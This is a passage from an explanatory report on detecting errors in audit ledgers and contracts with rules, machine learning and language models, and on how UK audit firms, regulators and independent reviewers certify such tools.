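Schreyer and colleagues planted about 100 anomalies in each of two ledgers, and their best network found all of them. It flagged 482 of 307,457 lines in one ledger and 1,080 of 172,990 in the other. About 20% of the flagged lines in the first ledger were planted anomalies, and about 9% in the second. But the researchers had selected networks that caught every planted anomaly, which an auditor can't do with a client's ledger because nobody knows where the errors are.

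Some of the flags that didn't match a planted anomaly were useful too. When the researchers reviewed them, they found entries in the wrong account and entries with no currency. Counting all of these flags as false alarms therefore makes the total too high.

*Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues, 2026), which reports work from 2024, compares rules with machine learning on a synthetic ledger of 51,076 entries, 573 of them anomalous. The rules flagged the 1,000 largest entries, large cash payments, late entries, and entries posted at weekends or outside working hours. The researchers also used an autoencoder and an isolation forest. An isolation forest splits the data at random until each entry is alone, and unusual entries tend to need fewer splits.

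| Method | Flags | Anomalies found | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10,592 | 573 | 10,019 | 0 |
| Autoencoder | 511 | 138 | 373 | 435 |
| Isolation forest | 6,100 | 554 | 5,546 | 19 |
| Isolation forest, keeping only flags that the rules share | 1,768 | 554 | 1,214 | 19 |
| Isolation forest with the rules' results as extra input | 2,454 | 573 | 1,881 | 0 |

The rules found every anomaly because the researchers had planted anomalies only among entries that the rules flag. For the same reason, discarding flags on entries that the rules had not flagged could not remove any anomalies. On a real ledger, it might remove many, including kinds that no rule was written to catch.

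The autoencoder's threshold also contributed to its poor result. The researchers flagged the 1% of entries with the largest reconstruction errors, which came to 511. The ledger contained 573 anomalies, so even a perfect ranking would have missed 62. A percentile threshold fixes the number of entries to review regardless of how many are wrong, so it would flag 511 entries even in a ledger of the same size with no errors.

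Language models can also detect anomalies, but their results vary widely. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 5,000 synthetic entries, 50 of them anomalous. An 8-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral found 48 of the anomalies and raised 12 false alarms. A larger Mistral model found 49 but raised 711 false alarms. On a real ledger, the researchers included the isolation forest's result in the prompt, and one model's false alarms rose from 32 to 1,973 when they removed it. They had no record of which real entries were wrong, so they scored the models against the results of rule-based tests. The real-ledger figures therefore measure agreement with those tests rather than success at finding errors.

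A detector can also score well overall while finding few anomalies of most types. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) planted five types of anomaly in four real ledgers and examined the 100 entries that each of nine detectors ranked as most unusual. On the largest ledger, with about 280,000 postings, an autoencoder and two related methods each had an average of 98 anomalies in their top 100. But at least 95 of those 98 were of one type, postings to a previously unused account. These postings stand out because a new account gets its own column in the data, and the network has no pattern from which to reconstruct it.

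Another detector, which measures how far each entry is from its nearest neighbours, found only 34 anomalies in the first 100 entries it flagged, but they covered at least two types. An auditor worried about several kinds of fraud might prefer it. None of the nine detectors found more than 15% of the entries in which the account on the other side of the transaction was new. The data recorded how often that account appeared but usually had no column for the account itself, and this small decision about data preparation made all nine detectors miss most of these entries.

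### Ranking and calibration

A detector can rank items well without showing how likely each one is to be wrong. If auditors have time to check 670 contracts, a good ranking is enough, because they can check the top 670. But to decide whether the next contract is worth checking, they need the probability that it is wrong.

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and actual frequency. If a tool is well calibrated, about one in five of the contracts that it scores at 20% contain an error. A tool can be well calibrated without ranking contracts usefully, and the reverse is also possible. In the worked example, 2% of the contracts are wrong, so a tool that scored every contract at 2% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Dividing all of a well-calibrated tool's scores by four would leave the ranking unchanged but make every probability too low.

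A firm can check calibration by grouping contracts with similar scores and counting the errors in each group. This takes many contracts when errors are rare. If the tool scores 300 contracts at 1%, the firm should find about three errors, and 12 would be strong evidence that the score is too low. With only 30 such contracts, the firm would expect less than one error, so finding one would be very weak evidence about calibration.

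### When a check is worth its cost

Let *C* be the cost of checking a contract, *M* the cost of missing an error and *p* the probability that the contract contains one. If auditors check the contract, they pay *C*. If they leave it, they pay *M* with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pM*. Checking is cheaper when

pM > C, or p > C/M

If a miss costs 50 times as much as a check, auditors should check every contract with more than a 2% chance of error. This assumes a check always finds the error. If it finds only nine errors in ten, the threshold rises to 1/(0.9 × 50), or about 2.2%.

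The cost of a miss is hard to estimate, since most small errors do no harm but a large one can lead to lawsuits. It also varies between contracts, so a firm need not use the same threshold for all of them. If missing an error in a very large contract would cost as much as 500 checks, that contract is worth checking when the chance of an error is above 0.2%. In the worked example, 20 of the 9,330 unflagged contracts, or 0.21%, are wrong. If large unflagged contracts are wrong at the same rate, they are just above the threshold, and auditors should read all the large contracts, flagged or not.

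The rule helps auditors decide where further checks will do most good. It doesn't excuse them from reaching reasonable assurance when checks are expensive.

The rule fails when the tool's scores are overconfident. Suppose the tool gives each of 1,000 contracts a 1% chance of error, but the true figure is 4%. Auditors following the rule would skip these contracts and miss 40 errors, which would cost as much as 2,000 checks. Reading all 1,000 contracts would have cost half as much. A test of the ranking alone would not reveal the problem, because the ranking may still be perfect.

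Overconfidence does less damage at the high end of the scale. If the tool gives a contract a 90% chance of error and the true chance is 50%, auditors should still read it. To decide which contracts to read, a firm mainly needs to know whether scores are accurate near 2%, where errors are rare and calibration is hardest to check.

### A lower threshold for the contract tool

At its first threshold, the contract tool catches 90% of the errors and flags 5% of the sound contracts. Suppose a lower threshold catches 95% of the errors but flags 15% of the sound contracts.

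| | First threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors flagged | 180 | 190 |
| False alarms | 490 | 1,470 |
| Contracts to check | 670 | 1,660 |
| Share of flags that are real | 27% | 11% |
| Errors missed | 20 | 10 |
| Reading time at half an hour each | 335 hours | 830 hours |
| Total cost if a miss costs 50 checks | 1,670 checks | 2,160 checks |
| Total cost if a miss costs 200 checks | 4,670 checks | 3,660 checks |

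The cost rule should be applied only to the contracts that the lower threshold adds. It adds 990 contracts and only ten errors, so each added contract has about a 1% chance of being wrong. If a miss costs as much as 50 checks, a contract is worth checking only when that chance is above 2%, so auditors should leave the added contracts alone. Although 11% of all flags at the lower threshold are real, this is the wrong figure to compare with 2%, because most of those errors would have been flagged at the first threshold anyway. The lower threshold becomes cheaper when a miss costs more than 99 checks.

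Adding a second model could also catch ten more errors. If its misses had a correlation of 0.44 with the first model's, ten errors would still be missed, as with the lower threshold, but there would be 751 false alarms instead of 1,470.

### How the FRC's example firm selects contracts

The firm in the FRC's contract-review illustration sets its threshold by judgement instead of calculating probabilities. Its technical accounting and audit teams choose the risk indicators and weight each one by how reliably, in their experience, it points to risk. The tool adds up the weights to get each contract's score.

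The following weights and contracts are invented. Auditors test the contracts that score above 4.

| Indicator | Points available | Contract A | Contract B | Contract C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to a refund | 3 | 3 | 0 | Unsure |
| Longer than five years | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Payment depends on a later event | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Control of the goods passes over time | 0 to 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Score | | 5 | 4 | 3 or 6 |

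The auditors test contract A but not contract B. If the firm lowered the threshold to 3, they would test both. If the language model overlooks only the refund clause in contract A, the score falls from 5 to 2 and the contract drops out of the sample without anyone noticing.

Contract C promises a "credit for unused services", and the model can't determine whether this counts as a refund. Its prompts call for human judgement when it is unsure whether to extract a passage or how to evaluate one, so the tool sends the question to an auditor. The firm provides criteria for answering it. If the auditor decides the credit is a refund, the contract scores 6 and enters the sample.

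The firm chooses the threshold by working backwards from the assurance it needs about revenue. It considers how much of that assurance its other procedures will provide, how thoroughly auditors will test each selected contract and how accurately the tool reads contracts. It then sets a threshold that it judges will provide the rest, using other risk-based sampling methods as a benchmark. Before release, a separate team works out which combinations of indicators, real and hypothetical, would exceed the threshold and considers whether those results make sense.

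This process draws on experience that a newly built detector lacks, but the resulting score is not a probability. A contract that scores 6 is not necessarily twice as likely to be wrong as one that scores 3. To apply the cost rule, the firm would have to find out how often contracts with each score were wrong. If three of 300 past contracts with a score of 4 were wrong, the estimate would be 1%, though with only three errors the true figure could easily be 2%.

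### Whether language models know when they are unsure

Escalation works only if the tool reports low confidence in the judgements it gets wrong. Schindler (2026) argues in *The most useful question about AI in audit* that an audit is defensible when the right questions go back to a human. If the contract tool reports high confidence on 18 of the 20 contracts it misses, escalation can catch at most the other two.

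The simplest way to gauge a language model's confidence is to ask the model. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that the answer is more generated text, and may reflect how people in the training data express confidence instead of how often the model is right. The paper cites earlier research in which models were systematically overconfident when asked in common ways, and their assessments became less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of material.

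Small models' stated confidence is especially unreliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. A rule that sends only low-confidence answers to a person would therefore rarely send any from these models.

Results for larger models are more mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (one if the answer is right, zero if it is wrong). Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A model that is 90% confident scores 0.01 on a question it gets right and 0.81 on one it gets wrong.

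Two of the models beat the human tester. Several did worse than a baseline that answers at random and states its confidence accordingly, despite reasonable accuracy. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. An audit firm can't use these rankings to choose a model, because the human baseline was a single tester and multiple-choice questions are much tidier than contracts. But the results are a reason to test confidence separately from accuracy, and to repeat the test after every update.

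Other signals may be better than the model's stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words is substantially better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reads an estimate of accuracy from inside the network. When the researchers steered the model's stated confidence to match that estimate, calibration improved in every model they tested. Both methods need access to the model's internal values, which many commercial suppliers don't provide.

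A firm can always correct the scores without changing the tool. If the tool has misread 4% of the contracts it scores at 1%, the firm can treat a score of 1% as 4%. This fixes the calibration but not the ranking. If the tool gives the same score to contracts it has read correctly and contracts it has misread, no correction to the score can separate them.

### Thresholds from held-out cases

Conformal methods set a threshold from the scores of cases that have known right answers and played no part in developing the tool, rather than relying on the tool's probabilities.

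Suppose a firm has 99 such contracts, all containing errors, and wants to miss no more than 5% of errors. It lists their scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the fifth lowest, so that the tool flags every contract with that score or a higher one. If a new wrong contract resembles the 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them. The tool misses it only if it falls below the fifth-lowest score, which covers five of the 100 positions. In general, a threshold at the *k*th lowest of *n* scores gives a miss rate of at most

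k/(n + 1)

The scores don't have to be calibrated or even be probabilities, so a firm could use this method with the weighted points in the contract tool. The firm needs at least 19 wrong contracts to promise a 5% miss rate, because with 18 the lowest rate it could promise is 1/(18 + 1), or about 5.3%.

The 5% miss rate is an average over many possible sets of 99 contracts. With any one set, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. The method also does not limit false alarms. If the tool can only catch 95% of errors by flagging 15% of sound contracts, a conformal threshold will also flag about 15% of them.

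The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the held-out ones. More precisely, the two sets must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined cases is equally likely. In the stress-test example, the tool missed 10% of errors at one client but 30% at another, where more of the wrong contracts had their terms split across documents. A conformal threshold set on the first client's contracts would likewise miss more errors at the second than the guarantee allows. If the held-out errors are seeded faults, the guarantee applies only to errors like the ones the testers planted.

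### Unusual entries that are sound, and wrong ones that look normal

Anomaly detection assumes that errors are rare and look different from ordinary entries, but many legitimate entries also look different. Gronewald and colleagues also tested their nine detectors on a synthetic ledger of a garden-tool company. For five of the detectors, including the autoencoder, 96 to 99 of the first 100 entries they flagged were legitimate postings to rarely used accounts, such as rent and utilities. The same kind of autoencoder got 98 out of 100 right on the largest real ledger but only about two here. Year-end adjustments and reversed entries cause similar false alarms in real ledgers, according to Schreyer and colleagues.

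Auditors can remove many false alarms by adjusting the detector to what is normal for the company, or by grouping similar flags so that one check clears them all. Errors that the company makes all the time are harder to catch. If it books the full value of every three-year contract in the first year, those entries are the ordinary pattern, and an autoencoder will reproduce them accurately and so not flag them. Someone who knows the accounting rules has to notice that the pattern is wrong.

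People who commit fraud also have reason to make their entries look ordinary. If they know that auditors look at cash payments above €1,500, they can pay €1,490. Supporters of machine learning reply that it is hard to make every combination of account, user, date and amount look normal at once. This is a fair point, but only for the fields that the detector compares.

In the garden-tool ledger, 20 entries settled a document from an unrelated kind of business transaction, though each entry looked ordinary by itself. None of the nine detectors found more than 5% of them in its first 1,000 entries, and a model trained with the right answers found none. When the researchers compared each settling entry with the document it referred to, by user, text and amount, all 20 came within the first 1,000. The comparison gave the software evidence that the single entries lacked. However, the ledger's generator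 had made these differences unusually clear, so real cases would be harder.

### Drift and scarce labels

A threshold that suits this year's contracts may not suit next year's. The company may start selling subscriptions, move to new accounting software or buy a competitor, and each change alters what counts as normal. The tool can also change when a supplier updates its model, so a firm that recertifies the tool after an update should also check that the threshold still works.

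Retraining an autoencoder on each year's ledger keeps it up to date, but it also learns to treat any new error that has become common as normal. An audit firm could keep last year's model and score the new ledger with both. Entries that only the old model scores as unusual would show auditors what has changed, and they could ask the company why.

Labels are scarce because nobody knows about every error in a real ledger, so researchers plant errors of their own. Auditors also produce some labels when they check whether a flag is right or wrong. Gronewald and colleagues tested whether a detector could learn from this feedback. A simulated auditor reviewed the 25 highest-ranked entries, the detector retrained on the results, and this repeated until the auditor had reviewed 100 entries.

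On the garden-tool ledger, feedback raised the average number of anomalies found from 40 to 68, but the average number of types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight. In each run, most of the anomalies found were of a single type that the detector had already ranked highly. These results come from only three runs on one synthetic ledger, but any detector that learns only from its own flags gets no information about the errors it never flags. Auditors could set aside some of their reviews for entries chosen at random, or for types of risk they have not yet seen, though they would probably find fewer errors at first.

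### Too many alarms

At five minutes each, the 10,592 entries that the rules flagged on the synthetic ledger would take nearly 900 hours to check. Nobody could give the last thousand the same attention as the first, but the cost rule assumes that each check works equally well however many came before. At its lower threshold, the contract tool flags 190 real errors. If the additional reading made auditors overlook 6% of them, they would find about 179, fewer than the 180 they would find by carefully reading the shorter list from the higher threshold. None of these studies measured how detection changes with the length of the list.

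Firms can instead decide how many items their auditors can examine properly and take that many from the top of the ranking. International guidance allows auditors to follow up only a selection of the items that automated tools flag. To stop one type of anomaly from filling the list, Gronewald and colleagues propose a score that divides the available checks equally among the types. With 100 checks and five common types, a detector gets credit for at most 20 anomalies of each type. By this measure, the nearest-neighbour detector, which found 34 anomalies, beat the autoencoder, which found 98. Auditors can give more weight to the types that worry them most, and this can change which detector scores highest.

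## Certification of an audit tool by the firm that uses it

In the UK, the audit firm itself decides whether a tool, with its prompts, threshold and rules for passing work to a person, works well enough for audit teams to use. Richard Moriarty, the FRC's chief executive, says the regulator's "role is not to regulate algorithms" but to regulate the people accountable for them, according to City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief*. Large firms usually give this decision to a central team. Once that team has certified a tool, audit teams can use it without repeating the tests.

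### A tool for a stated use

The FRC's 2026 guidance assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use. The same language model might read contracts in one tool and summarise board minutes in another, and the firm would certify each tool separately because different errors matter in each use and people review the output differently. Certifying the contract tool for choosing which contracts to test does not show that it can work out how much revenue a contract should produce.

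The firm decides how broadly to define the use, for example as "sales contracts" or only "sales contracts of software companies". With a broader definition, the firm needs fewer certifications, but each takes more work because the tests must cover every industry where teams might use the tool, such as shipping and construction. Some tests, such as whether the tool extracts text correctly from scanned pages, can count towards several certifications.

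Certifiers may also check whether the audit method built around the tool overstates what the tool can do. To do this, they need to understand auditing standards as well as software.

### Inputs, design and outputs

To certify an audit tool, a firm usually evaluates its inputs, examines how it is built, and tests its outputs. The firm can do the first two thoroughly for anything it wrote itself, but not for a model it buys from a vendor.

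| Part of the tool | What the firm can examine | What may be out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Language model from a vendor | Its settings, its outputs and any data the firm used to train it further | The original training data and the model's internal logic |
| Prompts written by the firm | The full text | Nothing |
| Prompts written by auditors during an audit | Nothing, because they don't exist yet | The full text |
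| The firm's library of accounting guidance | Whether it is complete, accurate, relevant and well indexed | Nothing |
| Other software from a vendor | Its outputs and any independent assurance the vendor provides | The code |

The FRC does not forbid firms from using components they can't examine, but expects them to consider more testing. Testing is weaker than examination in that it covers only the cases tested. Anyone who reads the code of a calculator that divides a three-year fee by three can see that it will do so for every contract, but a firm that tests a language model on 100 contracts has to judge how far the results extend to others.

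A model may also do better on published contracts that were in its training data than on a client's private ones, which would distort the firm's tests. The firm can't inspect the training data to rule this out, so it should test the model on contracts that have never been public, or alter the published ones.

A firm can fine-tune a vendor's model by training it further on the firm's own examples. The firm can examine those examples, but the FRC warns that fine-tuning can make a model worse at other tasks and undermine reliance on the vendor's tests. A firm that fine-tunes a model to recognise refund clauses should therefore check that it still reads payment terms correctly.

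### Limited release

A firm may let a few audit teams use a tool before certification is complete. These teams often still carry out the ordinary audit procedures in full, so the audit doesn't depend on an unproven tool.

Running both procedures reveals little about how many errors the tool misses. If ten teams each test 60 random contracts in the ordinary way, and 2% of contracts are wrong, they will find about 12 errors among the 600. A tool that misses 10% of errors would miss about one of these. Even if it caught all 12, its true miss rate could be as high as 22%, by the formula used for stress tests. A limited release is more useful for showing how people use the tool. Auditors may use it on unsuitable clients or misread its scores, and the firm can then tighten its instructions.

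Some large firms told the FRC that they try new tools on lower-risk audits first. This limits the harm from a bad tool, but the contracts in those audits may be simpler than the ones the tool is used on later.

### When to certify again

Both a certified tool and the work it is used for change over time. The FRC lists events that may lead a firm to recertify a tool, shown here with invented examples.

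| Event | Example for the contract tool |
|---|---|
| An update that materially changes performance | The vendor replaces the model that extracts clauses. |
| A materially different use | A team wants to use the tool on leases. |
| Problems in use | Auditors on three audits find refund clauses that the tool overlooked. |
| New standards, regulatory guidance or firm policies | A revised auditing standard requires stronger evidence about revenue. |
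| The passage of time | The firm last certified the tool three years ago. |

A firm can't know whether an update has materially changed the tool's performance until it tests the new version. It could run a short standard test after every update and repeat the full certification only if the results have changed.

### The FRC's review of six firms

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC certified automated tools. The regulator asked the firms for information in April 2024, discussed the answers with them that summer, and inspected their policies and a small sample of tools. The findings therefore describe practice in 2024 and rely largely on the firms' own accounts.

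The review covered tools that assess risk or gather audit evidence, including machine learning that looks for unusual journal entries. It left out generative AI because the firms were then using it only for aids such as chatbots. The firms acknowledged that their existing processes might not address the additional risks of AI, and planned to change those processes.

Most of the firms had well-established certification processes, though some had no formal written policy. All of them tested whether a tool worked as intended. The FRC also described good practice that only some firms followed:

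- Two firms recorded a tool's limitations, or restrictions on its use, as part of certification. The others left these to training and guidance.
- Two required a tool certified by their global network to have an owner in the UK and go through certification there too.
- Two asked each tool's owner to confirm every year whether anything had changed that might require recertification.
- One recertified every tool at least once every three years.

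A few older tools had never gone through the formal process, and some firms exempted tools that only a small number of teams used. When an audit team built its own data-analysis routine, the same team usually assessed whether it was reliable. Most firms had a form for this, but the wording sometimes suggested that it was optional.

None of the six firms formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the tools, typically to manage software licences. One firm compared usage with targets, which it could meet even if a tool made its audits worse. Accountancy Age reported that one firm had indicators of audit quality, but the FRC mentions only the usage targets.

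### What has changed since 2025

When it published its findings, the FRC said firms had begun to modernise their oversight, according to a press report reposted by CAalley, a website for Indian accountants. In the same report, Jefferis of KPMG UK called the impact of such tools a "subjective matter" and said the firm carefully tracked their adoption.

The 2026 guidance suggests that firms monitor how a tool's performance affects audit quality. According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, the guidance will be a basis for the regulator's future work on AI.

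The FRC's 2026 annual review gives little sign of whether firms now do this monitoring. For 2025/26, the FRC inspected how the six firms monitored whether their technology was used appropriately, and reported no significant findings on this at any firm. But a firm can monitor use without measuring the effect on quality, and the FRC does not report that any firm has started to measure that effect. In their published responses, BDO, Deloitte and EY describe investment in AI, while Forvis Mazars doesn't mention it. None of the four gives a figure for its tools' effect on audit quality.

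The FRC saw limited use of generative AI in the audits it inspected. Nearly all of those audits covered financial years ending between June 2024 and May 2025, so the inspections provide little evidence about tools that firms introduced later. In July 2026 the regulator said it would examine how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI in audits.

### How a firm could measure the effect on quality

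Jefferis has a point in that inspection results are a poor way to judge a single tool. Suppose 90% of a firm's audits pass internal inspection without the tool and 95% would pass with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of inspected audits needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.05² ≈ 431

The first bracket reflects the chosen significance level and chance of detection. The second adds the variances of a single pass-or-fail result in the two groups, and the divisor is the squared difference. In their latest published results, BDO, Deloitte and EY each inspected between 113 and 121 of their own audits. At that rate, a firm would need about seven years to inspect 862 audits, and the tool would have changed many times by then. Teams that choose to use the tool may also differ from those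 that don't.

A firm can learn more by examining the tool's work. During a limited release, the firm can compare the errors found in the contracts the tool selects with those found in an ordinary sample of the same size, which would be 180 against about 13 in the worked example. After release, auditors can read a random sample of unflagged contracts and record how long the work takes. These results would show whether the tool finds more errors for the same effort, but not whether the audit as a whole is better.

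A firm can't answer this question from usage figures or a list of measures it has taken. The FRC reviewed 11 BDO audits in which the firm had made specific changes to improve quality, and found that four still required improvement. Those changes were not AI tools, but the result shows why a firm should check outcomes as well as whether its staff have followed a plan.

### Whether an audit team can rely on the certificate

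The partner in charge of an audit usually sees little of the evidence behind a tool's certificate. The firm keeps that evidence centrally, while the audit file records how the team used the tool and what it concluded. The partner is still responsible for the audit.

The partner can reasonably rely on the certificate if the team uses the version the firm tested, in the way the firm tested it. The team must also carry out the review that the certifiers were counting on, and the certifiers must have been free to reject the tool. Each condition can fail without anyone on the audit team noticing.

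### When the vendor changes the model

In January, a firm might certify a contract tool that sends text to a vendor's model over the internet. If the vendor changes the model in March without telling its customers, the tool will have the same name, screens and version number, but a different model will read the contracts.

The controls that the FRC found at the six firms would probably not catch such a change. Firms generally did not check that teams were using only authorised, current versions. They relied on measures such as blocking downloads and deleting old software from laptops, which work when the firm or its staff install the software, but here nobody does. Firms also relied on a tool's owner to notice when it needed recertification, because owners normally help approve changes. An owner who was not asked to approve a change could truthfully confirm at the end of the year that they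 knew of none.

This case is hypothetical, and the FRC gives no example of it from an actual audit. But in Panda's test, the two Claude models gave opposite verdicts on the same unaltered statements, which shows how much a change of model can matter.

If the new model misses 20% of errors instead of 10%, the tool will overlook 40 errors instead of 20 at each client like the one in the worked example. A firm that screens four such clients a month and reruns its test set monthly could miss 80 more errors before noticing. The firm would do better to run the test set alongside each client's contracts, which takes little extra work because the answers are already known.

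The firm should compare the old and new models' results error by error. A new model that misses eight planted errors might look better than an old one that missed ten, even though all eight are in contracts with side letters that the old model read correctly.

If the vendor lets customers stay on a fixed version, the firm can keep using the one it tested until the vendor withdraws it. Recording the model version with every output would also help the firm find audits affected by a version change later, provided the vendor reports changes accurately.

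### When auditors write their own prompts

In a second case, the model stays the same but an auditor changes the instructions. The certified prompt asks for every refund right, but the auditor wants a shorter list and asks for contracts with "unusual refund terms". If nearly all the client's contracts allow refunds for 12 months, the tool may leave them out because they are not unusual, even though those refund rights may be the reason that revenue is wrong.

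Because certifiers can't test such prompts in advance, auditors in the FRC's contract-review illustration must choose from a library of prompts the firm has already tested. In the board-minutes illustration, an auditor who wants to change a prompt can ask a central technical team whether the change is appropriate. But even a large library won't cover every question a good auditor might ask.

A firm that wants to allow more freedom could test its staff's prompts as a group. It might ask 20 randomly chosen auditors to each write a prompt for the same task, then run all 20 prompts on contracts with planted errors. If results varied widely, the certificate should not extend to prompts written by staff. If all 20 did well enough, up to 14% of auditors' prompts could still be inadequate, by the same formula as before. The test would also cover only that task.

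Otherwise, the firm could treat a new prompt like a data-analysis routine built for one audit. The auditor would record the prompt's purpose, test it on a few contracts with known answers and keep the results on the audit file. These tests would provide much less evidence than central certification, so auditors would need to review the output more thoroughly.

### Errors that the certifiers expect people to catch

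The FRC does not set a pass mark for certification, so each firm decides how many errors it can tolerate. The number depends on how serious the errors are, how auditors will use the output and how much of it people will check. In the board-minutes illustration, the firm can tolerate more errors because an auditor also reads the minutes.

Suppose the tool omits 5% of the relevant matters, and an auditor who reads the minutes carefully notices 90% of the omissions. Then 0.5% of the relevant matters go unnoticed. If the auditor skims the minutes and notices only 30% of the omissions, 3.5% go unnoticed, seven times as many. The certifiers' decision then no longer holds, even though the tool is as accurate as it was during certification.

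Certification can encourage auditors to skim, since good test results can justify a lighter review. But if the certifiers accept more errors because they expect a careful review, and the auditors review lightly because the firm has certified the tool, each group is relying on a check that the other isn't making. The certificate should therefore state what kind of review the certifiers expect. During the limited release, the firm could also plant omissions in summaries to see how many its auditors notice, instead of assuming they notice nine in ten.

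### Whether the certifiers can refuse

Certifiers work for the firm that has paid for the tool and wants people to use it. Jefferis said KPMG UK aimed to put AI "in the hands of every auditor", according to CAalley. At the six firms, the people who approved a tool typically included its owner, specialists in audit methods and representatives of the business. The FRC does not report whether any of them had turned a tool down. Even if none had, that would not show that the approvals were too generous, since a firm may abandon weak tools before they reach certification.

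The freedom to refuse matters statistically as well as for the firm's culture. Suppose a firm will certify the contract tool if it misses no more than 10 of 100 planted errors. A tool with a true miss rate of 15% has about a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the certifiers can only send it back for another attempt, and the developers make changes that don't improve it, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, even if every attempt uses new test cases.

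Developers should still be able to fix a tool and try again, as the FRC expects them to. The firm can guard against lucky passes by setting the pass mark before testing begins, requiring a larger test after each failure and keeping the failed results with the certificate. Instead of refusing a certificate, certifiers can limit the tool to simpler contracts, require auditors to read every contract with a side letter, or keep the ordinary procedures running alongside it for another year.

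## Review and certification by an independent party

Certifiers who work for a firm may hesitate to reject a tool their employer has already bought. An independent reviewer doesn't answer to anyone who built, runs or depends on the tool, and so has less to lose by rejecting it.

The argument for independent review is that the reviewer will find a tool's faults and report them honestly, so people who can't examine the tool themselves can rely on the reviewer's findings. A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes a similar case about the most advanced AI models, objecting that the companies that build them also decide what counts as passing a safety test.

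The argument holds only if the reviewer has no reason to hide a fault, can notice faults that the firm overlooked, and sees evidence unaltered by the firm. The review must also examine whether the tool's errors reach the audit opinion, since that is what matters to readers of the accounts. A reviewer can easily meet one of these conditions and fail another.

### Four kinds of reviewer

| Reviewer | Who appoints and pays | What the reviewer usually examines | Main weakness |
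|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The firm, through its board | Whether the firm's own controls work | It belongs to the organisation it examines. |
| Paid outside reviewer | The firm | Whatever the contract covers | It may want the firm to hire it again. |
| Accredited certification body | The firm, while an accreditation body checks the certifier | Whether the firm meets a published standard | It also depends on fees, and the standard may not cover accuracy. |
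| Regulator | The state or a public body | Compliance with rules, usually in a sample | It often arrives after the firm has signed the opinion. |

An internal audit department checks its own organisation, unlike the outside auditors who check the accounts. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain that it reports directly to the board, which gives it some independence from the managers whose work it examines. An organisation can staff it with employees, put outside specialists under an internal head, or outsource all of it. Outsourcing tends to increase independence but exposes sensitive information to more people. By this definition, an audit firm's central certification team is not internal audit if it reports to the managers who want the tool used.

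In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the leading AI developers and consider internal audit too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance. Gomez and colleagues value internal audit because its access is usually deeper and more continuous than an outsider's. The two views are compatible, since a board may learn a lot from an internal audit even if a sceptical outsider would have no reason to trust it.

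Regulators don't depend on the firm for fees or need its permission to inspect its tools, but they have limited time. The FRC (2025), for example, inspected only a small sample of tools when it reviewed the six firms.

### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation manages its use of AI. An organisation can hire an accredited certifier to check whether it meets the standard. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the check establishes whether management processes exist, and both Anthropic and OpenAI hold accredited certificates that cover model development as well as products. Neither certificate is evidence that any particular answer from that company's models is correct.

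An audit firm with this certificate might have a good procedure for testing tools, assigning owners to them and recording problems, but its contract tool could still miss 20 of the 200 wrong contracts. If the procedure tolerated a 10% miss rate, a certifier could truthfully find that the firm had followed it. A certificate would be more useful against the organisational gaps that the FRC found in 2024, such as missing written policies.

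ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it governs their impartiality but doesn't address whether they share technology with the organisation they certify, or whether that organisation could have altered its records. For example, an impartial certifier might read a firm's test results using the same language model that is inside the firm's tool.

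### Whether the EU AI Act applies to audit tools

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, education and individual credit decisions, while Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Neither annex lists the audit of company accounts, so the contract tool is probably not high-risk. A compliance tool might be high-risk if it monitors or evaluates individual employees, because Annex III includes some uses of AI to manage workers.

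Even for high-risk systems, the main duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law adopted in June 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. High-risk systems will then have to keep automatic logs and allow human oversight. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the AI Act does not require logs that reveal tampering. The Act also allows some developers to assess their own systems, while others need an outside body to do it.

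Companies that supply the underlying language models and sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must have outsiders evaluate their models, as far as they can find qualified evaluators. These evaluations concern large-scale dangers such as help with cyberattacks, so an audit firm can't treat them as tests of how well a model reads refund clauses. According to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a firm that modifies a vendor's model may also take on duties of its own, though the law doesn't make clear how large the change must be.

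### Grading independence on three axes

Rules on independence usually classify an auditor only as independent or not. New York City, for example, has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of independence concerns only the auditor's relationship with the company. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading independence from 0 to 3 on three axes.

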